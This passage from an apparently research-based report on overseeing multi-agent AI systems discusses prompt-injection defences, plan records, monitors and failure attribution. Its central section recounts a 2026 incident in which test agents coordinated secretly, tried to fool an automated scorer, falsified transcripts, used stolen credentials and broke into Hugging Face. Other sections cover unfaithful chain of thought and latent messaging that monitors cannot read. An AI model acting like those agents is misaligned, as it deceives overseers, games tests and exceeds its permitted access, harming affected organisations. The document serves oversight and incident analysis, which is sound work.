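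In the hospital, the privileged model would write the export, cleaning, join and publishing steps without seeing any appointment notes. The hostile note could still mislead the quarantined model into returning a false value, such as the wrong clinic name, but the note could not add a step that sends the table elsewhere. If the quarantined model returned a false recipient address, the interpreter could block the call under a policy that recipients must come from the user's request.

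*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) groups CaMeL with similar designs. In the simplest relevant one, an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. The text can then affect the contents of an action, such as the wording of an email, but not which actions the agent takes. The designs share the principle that untrusted text should not be able to trigger consequential actions once an agent has read it.

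These designs change the argument about full holders because they let a component hold the whole plan without seeing the data. They also produce the plan in a form that an overseer can read before work starts. But they protect the plan from outsiders, which would not have helped the hospital because nobody attacked it. If the privileged model misread the request as "names removed", it would write a flawed program and the interpreter would run it.

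The labels on the data might still stop the leak. If both exports carried the label "hospital staff only", the joined table would inherit it, and the interpreter would block its publication to the supplier. But the totals per clinic also come from patient data, so they would inherit the label too. Somebody at the hospital would have to write an exception before the totals could be published, perhaps for those that cover at least ten patients. The protection therefore depends on how well people write and maintain these policies.

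Separation also makes the planner less flexible. It can plan for some outcomes in advance, such as an empty export, but it cannot react to findings it doesn't see. This matters little for a dashboard but much more for open-ended research. An organisation might use a separated planner for jobs that involve sensitive data and a fixed procedure, and accept more risk for other jobs.

### Testing the arguments against an outside record

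If each agent holds part of the plan and an outside record holds all of it, the group gets much of the benefit of having an agent that knows the full plan, without any agent knowing it. This arrangement addresses some of the arguments better than others.

The record makes harmful combinations of tasks visible only to someone who reads across the tasks. If the hospital stored the record but nobody opened it, the leak would still happen, and the record would help only the investigators. A program could read every revision and alert the officer when a change affects data that leaves the hospital. C and D's switch from totals to patient rows would trigger an alert.

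Coherence is less of a problem than it first appears, because an agent can look up its own task and the tasks connected to it, much as Shapiro's participants can find out about the parts that concern them. The hospital can still have an orchestrator that assigns the work, but the orchestrator's copy of the plan is no longer the official one, and a replacement can start from the record.

The record cannot stop anything by itself. Nian and colleagues point out that an inspection before deployment cannot show what agents will do, and that a review afterwards cannot recover evidence that nobody captured. Only software that operates during the run can observe an action as it happens and create protected evidence of it. The hospital therefore needs to connect the record to the publishing tool, so that the tool can block publication under a version the officer has not approved.

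This connection creates a new single point of failure. If the record is unavailable, C can probably keep cleaning data under its existing assignment, since a mistake there is easy to undo. D shouldn't publish, because nobody can recall the data once the supplier has it. The hospital could decide in advance which tasks may continue without the record and which have to wait.

The outside record is also an attractive target. An attacker who breaks into it learns the whole plan, and one who can alter it may be able to change what the agents do. Hash chains and signatures would reveal changes to old entries but would not stop an attacker from reading them. The record is still easier to defend than an orchestrator, because it is a store with a few fixed operations and doesn't interpret text, so a hostile note stored in it would not change how it operates.

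That advantage disappears if an AI model monitors the record. The monitor would itself hold the full plan, and it would read reasons and purposes written by agents, which might contain injected instructions. A misled monitor could approve something harmful or raise false alarms. The hospital could limit the damage by letting the monitor pause an action and alert a person, but not assign work, call tools or approve anything. It could also build the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems.

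### Who may read the record

If every agent could read the whole record, every agent would hold the whole plan, and the third arrangement would become the second. The hospital therefore has to set access for each reader, roughly as organisations share information with staff on a need-to-know basis.

| Reader | What it could see | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Worker agent | The goal and its conditions, its own task, and the inputs and outputs of connected tasks | The status of its task; proposals for changes |
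| Orchestrator | The task graph, assignments and open assumptions | Assignments, within the approved limits |
| Monitoring program | The whole plan and its revisions | Nothing, but it could hold an action |
| Data protection officer | The whole plan, and the trace when needed | Approvals and limits |
| Supplier | The description of what it receives and the conditions on its use | Nothing |

Under these rules, D would know that it should receive totals from task 5 and that the dashboard must not identify patients. It could therefore recognise its request for patient rows as a change to the plan. It would not see how the officer checks revisions.

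Even overseers don't always need the full plan. A reviewer worried about one action can trace the arrows in the task graph back from it. In the hospital example, tracing back from the publication leads to all seven tasks, so the reviewer still has to read everything. In a job with 300 tasks, perhaps 20 would feed into a particular publication, and the reviewer could read only those. This selection is far better than a random sample because it follows the data, but it misses any connection that the graph leaves out. For instance, it would miss an export that C found in shared storage and used without telling anyone.

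Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how auditors collect, keep and redact evidence, not as part of the definition of auditability. So privacy can justify redacting a record, but the hospital should check that it can still apply its rules to the redacted version. The system could also log each time a person or program reads the whole plan. Otherwise an employee could browse every department's plans without any record of it.

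Access to the whole plan is not enough if reviewers judge it in pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a puzzle about group decisions that shows why. Three colleagues will take a train only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on a different point, so all three oppose taking it. But if they vote on each point separately, every point passes two to one, and the group takes the train.

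The hospital could make the same mistake with three reviewers who vote separately on whether a plan is lawful, accurate and anonymous. Each might find a different fault, and the plan would then pass every vote two to one, although none of them would have approved it. They could avoid this by also voting on the plan as a whole, or by letting any reviewer block it.

### Records that cross organisations

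The outside record works best when one organisation runs every agent. If the supplier builds the dashboard with its own agent, the hospital needs the supplier's agreement to make that agent write to the hospital's record. The A2A protocol, for example, leaves each owner's plan private.

Grosz and Kraus can represent a plan that leaves out how another party does its part. In their example, Dan gets noodles from Tony in a barter deal, and Dan's plan includes a recipe for making the deal but not for making the noodles. The hospital's plan could likewise include the step "supplier builds the dashboard" without the supplier's internal tasks. That is often enough for coordination, but for oversight the hospital also needs to know which data the supplier receives, whether the supplier passes it on, and what it returns.

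The department describes what it calls federated governance, in which several organisations accept common rules for their agents. The rules can require them to share relevant monitoring data, so that someone can look for patterns across all the agents and trigger an automatic halt. The department compares this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle routinely because they work within a shared framework. Under such rules, each organisation could keep its own detailed plan, and the common record could contain only transfers between organisations and the conditions on those transfers.

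Without such an agreement, nobody can be sure of holding the whole plan. The hospital would then have to set its limits at the last point it controls, the transfer of data to the supplier. If it sends only totals that each cover at least ten patients, it has much less need to know what the supplier's agents do with them.

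## When agents form a plan outside the record: the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test made a collective plan that no official document contained, and they broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while pursuing it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later reconstructed much of that plan in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26.

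### From separate tasks to a shared plan

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness. The agent must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them apart. The official plan was therefore a list of separate tasks, with no arrows between them and no orchestrator.

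Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software package store that all the agents used. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

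The agents' shared goal was to make the automated scorer pass them on tasks they couldn't do. They soon worked out how to produce any flag without using the weakness. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts (each agent's trace, including its chain of thought) to see how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

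In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days acting on an assumption they hadn't verified, as the AI Village agents did with their contact list. Here, though, verifying it would have helped the agents cheat sooner.

### A coordinator without the whole plan

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became an important coordinator. It reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11. Of 30 agents they randomly sampled, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with it, sometimes through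 other agents that had passed on parts of their work.

Some of these assignments made agents behave in ways that would be hard to understand from their own transcripts. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group. An agent that agreed might disable the software it was supposed to break into, and so almost certainly fail its task. Someone who read only the actions in its transcript would probably think the agent had made a mistake.

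However, the coordinator had only part of the plan. Other agents directed most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator lost interest when the attack did not produce what it was looking for. An overseer who read only the coordinator's transcript would have learned a lot about the attempts to fool the scorer but little about the break-in.

Tracing assignments would not have been enough either. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. The labels overlap, and nobody checked them carefully, but they suggest that most agents chose to join after reading the board. A delegation chain cannot explain that choice, so an investigator also needs to know what each agent had read.

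### The agents' own planning rules

The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could be the "owner" of a shared file or line of work. Agents could use HOLD to ask others to pause and VETO to block a proposal.

Sometimes the rules worked well. One team's shared storage held a file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked up how another agent had handled a similar case. It then announced a countdown to give others time to object, and restored the file when nobody did. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

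At other times they were a formality. One agent announced a high-stakes action, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

The agents also had trouble identifying who was giving orders. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that anyone had authorised it to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

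These conventions resemble parts of a plan record, with owners, approvals and protection against forgery, but they had no link to a person with authority. One agent that had obtained login details for a cloud service reasoned that it was free to check what they gave access to, because no HOLD prohibited it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. Both agents treated other agents' opinions as the authority for what they could do. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct, but none that had done so.

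### How the investigators rebuilt the plan

The investigators had two main sources: a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They combined them in four steps.

1. **Finding the messages.** The copied part of the software store had about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with "zz", which narrowed these to 1.2 million. Most were fragments of files that agents had split across hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.
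2. **Matching messages to agents.** An AI model went through the transcripts and picked out the most important messages each agent had written or read. It also described what the agent was doing at the time. By matching writers with readers, the investigators could follow an idea or an assignment from one agent to the next.
3. **Putting events in order.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock.
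4. **Sorting the work.** Another model assigned messages to 56 kinds of work, which the investigators merged into broader groups. The model could not reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so they combined the two.

The third step of the method assumes that every step in a transcript takes the same time. If an agent saw a clock at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:10, the method would date the fourth step to 14:04, even if the agent had spent eight minutes on the second. To test the method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger than this in stretches where agents rarely saw a clock.

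An error of a few minutes hardly affects an account of a four-day incident, but it could matter in a shorter one. In the hospital example, C sent the patient rows two minutes after D asked for them. If a reviewer had to estimate both times, C might appear to have acted first.

The messages were hard to understand without the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Until then they had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent.

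The reconstruction depended partly on luck. The agents wrote mostly in abbreviated English, marked their messages with the same two letters, usually kept the same names, and apparently deleted nothing important. Investigators would have found it much harder to follow a group that used a private code or regularly cleared its messages.

### What was missing

| Gap | What the investigators did about it | What remains uncertain |
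|---|---|---|
| Times of individual actions | Estimated them from clocks the agents saw | The order of events that were close together |
| Messages sent through other channels | Searched the transcripts for signs of them | What agents exchanged on outside services |
| Parts of transcripts lost when agents' computers reset, or cut off early | Estimated that resets removed 3% to 4% of activity | What the agents did in the missing parts |
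| Possible changes to the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20 | Looked for successful edits or deletions and found none | Whether agents changed anything on July 19, after gaining control of more of OpenAI's systems |

Wijk and colleagues estimated how complete their transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a probable author for six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and contained a little over 90% of that activity.

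If 93 of 100 sampled messages are traceable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The sample also came only from the main board, so it doesn't measure how much agents did elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the software store. This estimate was consistent with the investigators' own understanding, but they did not examine it carefully.

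The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search for agents that had used the board produced the larger set. With it, the investigators discovered the falsified tool calls and could trace the large joint projects. Searching only for agents that broke in can miss those that planned, recruited or prepared tools, so it is better to begin with every agent that used the shared channel.

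### Falsified transcripts

The agents experimented with falsifying their transcripts to make it look as if they had obtained their flags properly. About 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, contain a tool call that did not happen as recorded. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST".

All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. There were probably more than they found, because their search missed at least one case they already knew about, and a more careful falsification might leave no sign. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript.

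The agents' reasoning was useful evidence. They discussed their tests openly in their chains of thought and showed no interest in altering that text, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. Other agents might be more careful, especially if they learned that people had caught agents by reading their chains of thought.

The two reports seem to disagree about which records the falsification affected. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

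### The cost of the investigation and its AI analysts

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, not counting anyone's time. Some of the credits went on analyses of the smaller set that they later repeated, so another investigation of this size might cost less. Few organisations could spend close to this much on an ordinary incident.

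Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second analyst had made the same mistake as the agents by treating the consent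 of other agents as real permission.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though no team of people could have read so much in six days. A model from another developer might have been safer for at least some of the checks.

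### The terms of access

The obvious objection to the investigation is that OpenAI had considerable control over it. OpenAI set the dates it covered and supplied the data, and the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

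OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing credits.

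Wijk and colleagues also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except what they note in the text. They consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement worked. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps, and the larger set of transcripts showed that some tool calls were false. But the arrangement depended on OpenAI's cooperation. If OpenAI had refused to share more data, the public would have had a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators also had to trust OpenAI's statement that it had not edited the transcripts, although they saw no sign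 that it had.

### The warning of June 27

The agents had used at least one message board before the one that led to the attack. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. Around May 26, one of its internal teams noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board.

On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software store as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

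The store failed on July 4 because the agents' activity overloaded it. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not yet recognised that the board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. By July 8, the agents had a new board running.

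OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. A July 19 alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems led to the discovery.

A plan record for the test could have been as short as "each agent works alone, on one task, using one specified weakness." Staff with that record could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the messages, because any message between agents departed from the plan. But the staff on June 27 had already worked out what the agents were doing. They also needed a rule for what to do next and a way to make sure the finding reached someone who could stop the tests.

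Many of the changes OpenAI describes address this problem:

- Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of its most advanced models. OpenAI aims to extend them to all work in which a model can use tools.
- The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the staff who are on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
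- A new protocol will list the behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who can stop the work.
- OpenAI is building tools that can halt all tests of a given type at once.

The 30-minute rule would probably have made a difference in June, since the alert was clearly not false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this assessment itself, with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not examine it.

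The changes help less with reconstructing a future incident. OpenAI's published plan does not mention recording the time of every action, preserving the parts of transcripts that resets erase, or keeping a copy of agents' messages where the agents cannot alter it.

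## How much reviewers can learn from the record

The Hugging Face investigators' AI analysts made mistakes even with a budget that few reviewers could match. Researchers have measured how well AI models can find the cause of a failure in a multi-agent system's logs, and how often people agree on that cause.

### Finding the agent and the step

Most later work builds on the test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025). They collected 184 logs of failed jobs from 127 multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The decisive step is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the hospital's job, that step would probably be the orchestrator's change from "no patient may be identifiable" to "names removed".

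The researchers asked GPT-4o for the same two answers in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it went through the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

The model was best at naming the agent at fault when it read the whole log, with 53.5% of answers correct, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at naming the step where the fault occurred when it read one step at a time, but only 14.2% of those answers were correct, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step close to 0% of the time.

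The guesses were more useful taken together. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help a hospital explain a particular leak.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer methods do better. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to recognise the decisive step from the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads each step of a log, instead of asking the model for its answer. ReCast found the right step in 45% of the Who&When logs from automatically assembled teams and 33% of those from Magentic-One, compared with 32% and 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time.

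ReCast also reached 91% on the Who&When Pro dataset, but this is weak evidence of how well it would do in real investigations. The failures in that dataset are synthetic, the logs average fewer than eight steps, and ReCast had trained on other logs from the same collection.

Its ranking of steps may be more useful than its single best guess. On logs from Captain-Agent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, the right step came first in 36% of cases and was among the top five in 78%. A person could read and judge five steps, but would have to work out why each one looks suspicious, because the ranking doesn't explain it.

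### Long logs

Real jobs can be much longer than these. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error. In one travel-planning run, an agent treated the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the budget repeatedly and corrected a different mistake, but the lodging price stayed wrong.

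The best of five existing methods, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, found the exact step in 13.2% of these runs. The researchers' own method, which uses the same model, reached 24.1%. It works in three stages:

1. It summarises each segment of the log and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps.
2. It retrieves the original text of those steps, together with any earlier assignments that may have led to them.
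3. It asks whether the agent introduced the error or carried out an assignment that already contained it.

The third stage covers what the hospital's investigators need to know about worker agent C, which a reader can determine only if the system recorded the assignment. When a log has no assignments, anyone using the method has to judge the steps without them.

The method named the responsible role correctly in 51.1% of runs, but always naming the role most often at fault in each source of logs would still have been right in 40.3%.

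### Experts disagree too

People also find this difficult. When two annotators read the same LongRCA log, they chose the same role in 66% of pairs and exactly the same step in 40%. In 38% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. The researchers resolved these disagreements before they scored any AI model, so a model's 24% can't be compared directly with the annotators' 40%. Still, the figures suggest that the question itself accounts for part of the difficulty.

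Annotators seem to agree less as logs get longer and more technical. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people annotate each failed run. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, their agreement was 0.91 on customer service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120 steps.

The answer also depends on the definition of responsibility. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and another was supposed to catch it, the second agent is held responsible. Suppose the hospital had told worker agent D to compare the dashboard with the original request, and D had missed the patient rows. The orchestrator would probably still be responsible under the Who&When rule, but D would be responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule.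 Both answers would be useful, since the hospital would want to fix both problems.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that a failure often has several valid explanations. In its tests, models performed well when they could answer several times and were scored against the views of several experts. The earlier, near-random results may therefore have come partly from accepting only one step as correct. It seems safer for an investigator to ask an AI model for several possible causes, with the evidence for each, than for a single cause.

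### What a fuller trace is worth

Who&When's logs contain what agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from those logs alone. They therefore built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and a programming agent. It includes the full input to every agent at every step, the task, the agents' set-up and the design of the system.

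They then removed parts of the trace and measured how much worse an AI investigator became.

| What the investigator could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The recorded inputs helped reviewers most in finding the step. In the hospital case, a log of outputs alone would show that C sent patient rows to D, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether C had ignored the condition about patients or never received it.

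These figures come from tests in which the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy in identifying the step from the full trace fell from 30% to 26%. Hospital investigators would be between these two cases, because they would know that patient data had leaked but not exactly what each agent should have done.

Chen and colleagues also let the investigator rerun the system from a suspicious step with a correction, which raised step accuracy to 33%. That gain is small given the work of preserving a copy of the whole system. Rerunning the system could also be risky in a hospital, because it would need patient data again.

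When the decisive error was in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the investigator found it only 8% of the time, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Early errors are common in Magentic-One, and Chen and colleagues link them to the orchestrator's first decisions about planning and routing. They suggest that a bad division of the work may look reasonable until later steps fail. Even a full trace is therefore least helpful for finding mistakes in the plan itself. An approver who read the plan before the work started would at least be looking where these mistakes are made, although this experiment didn't test whether people would spot them.

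### Monitoring messages, tasks or both

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, tested what a monitor can detect from agents' interactions, from the state of their tasks, or from both. Their system, iCORE, keeps three things:

- a graph of the agents' actions and what they produced;
- a graph of the tasks, with the status of each and the agent assigned to it;
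- links from each change in the task graph to the action that caused it and the evidence for it.

The researchers looked for two kinds of fault: an entry about the work that lacks valid evidence, such as when an agent marks a task complete without proof, and a task that belongs to one agent when another could do it noticeably better. To create faults, they removed evidence, gave tasks to the wrong agent, delayed checks and made agents stall.

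The table gives each monitor's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the monitor found none of the faults. The first number in each cell is for simulated agents that did not use a language model, and the second is for agents that did.

| What the monitor could read | Unsupported work | Poorly assigned work |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions only | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0 / 0 |
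| Task state only | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| A trace, judged by a language model | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Interactions, task state and links | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The zeros are the most informative results. A monitor that read only interactions had no information about which agents suited which tasks, so it could not find any poor assignments. A monitor that read only the task state could not check whether anything had happened to justify an entry. In the hospital, the first monitor would see C send a file to D but not that task 5 allowed only totals, and the second would see that task 5 was complete but not what C had sent.

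The perfect scores in the last row are much weaker evidence. The researchers define both faults in terms of the same three records this monitor reads, so it can calculate the answer from them.

A better test is whether the agents' work improved. When the full monitor reported faults to the agents and checked their repairs, the simulated agents' final results scored 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.64 when it had the same information but stayed silent. For the language-model agents, the scores were 0.67 and 0.36. With the best monitor that had only partial information, the simulated agents scored 0.67 and the language-model agents 0.50. Acting on an incomplete record apparently improves the agents' work more than keeping a complete record that nobody acts on.

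Hiding the links also lowered the final score, from 1.00 to 0.69, in a separate test with several kinds of fault at once. In another test, the researchers made the checks on evidence unreliable, so that wrong results often passed. The monitor's own measure of quality barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, while the real results fell from 1.00 to 0.70. A hospital could therefore have a well-linked record in which every check had passed and still not know that the evidence was false.

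The experiment was also very simple. The agents chose from prepared actions that came with the values they needed and templates for the evidence. The language model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and ran on only three of the six kinds of task. In the hospital, the harm came from an arrangement that C and D devised together. No prepared list would have included it, and it is unclear how well such a monitor would interpret a new kind of action described in ordinary language.

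### What a record of outcomes misses

Recording only whether each job succeeded can hide a lot, as Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) show in *Beyond Task Completion*. They examined how an agent reached each successful result on τ-bench, a test in which the agent handles simulated customers' requests to an airline or a shop under a written policy.

GPT-5 read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had:

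- obeyed the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
- done what it claimed to have done;
- reported data accurately;
- followed the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

About 27% of GPT-5's successes failed on at least one of these points, as did 76% to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. For shop requests, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% when successes with violations were excluded. It completed 58% of tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

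The ranking of the models changed too when the procedure counted as well as the outcome. On shop requests, Mistral scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% on outcome alone, but with procedure included Mistral scored 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 27%. A company that chose its agent by outcome alone might well choose the one that breaks more rules.

The judgments seem fairly reliable. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases in which the judge had found a violation in an apparent success, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The headline figures also count all violations equally, so an unanswered question counts as much as a refund the policy forbids.

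The hospital's job would have looked like a success in a record of outcomes, since the agents published a dashboard with working filters. To judge the procedure, reviewers need a written rule to compare it with. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot check the unwritten standards that experts follow, and "never send row-level data to a supplier" might easily be an unwritten standard.

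### Whether agents do what they say

A plan record is a poor guide to the work if agents write one thing and do another. In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-5's claims about its actions matched its tool calls in 99% of shop conversations and 93% of airline ones. For Mistral, the figures were 93% and 79%. A recurring GPT-5 failure was to promise an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never make the tool call. In a plan record, such a promise would look like an assigned task about to start.

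These were short promises by single agents. Longer plans give an agent more chances to depart from them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who identified plan deviation as a distinct kind of failure across 10,000 runs. They found that a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Agents evidently follow plans closely enough for a bad one to mislead them. That is a reason to review a plan's content carefully and not to force agents to follow one they discover is wrong. Such agents should propose a revision instead.

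An agent's chain of thought may not reveal its real intentions to reviewers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible explanation that left out why the answer had changed.

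Both models are old, and an unfaithful explanation of a quiz answer does not mean an agent could hide a long project. Complicated work may require a model to reason in writing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors generally caught more when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they could see only its actions and outputs. Agents in the Hugging Face attack discussed their plans openly.

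This makes chain of thought better evidence of what an agent considered than of what it didn't. If C wrote "D needs patient rows for the filter", investigators would have a strong lead, which they could check against D's message. If C wrote nothing about privacy, they could not conclude that C had never received the privacy condition without looking at its inputs. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about logs in general. In their view, the most important thing for a log to show is what each agent had in front of it when it acted, not snippets of its reasoning.

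### When agents exchange numbers instead of text

All these methods assume that agents communicate in a form people can read. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025) describes LatentMAS, a design for which that assumption is false. Normally, a language model turns its internal numbers into words, and the next agent turns the words back into numbers. In LatentMAS, an agent reasons in these numbers and passes them directly to the next agent, so only the last agent has to produce text.

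The attraction is speed and accuracy. Zou and colleagues report that runs were about four times as fast as in comparable groups that used text, and that accuracy was up to 14.6% higher.

Nobody can read these messages, which is a drawback for oversight. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator sent C its assignment for task 5 in this form. The system could save the numbers, and a tamper-evident log could prove that nobody had changed them, but the data protection officer could not tell whether they meant "totals only" or "patient rows". The tool calls in the trace would still show the officer which tables C read, but not what the orchestrator had asked it to do.

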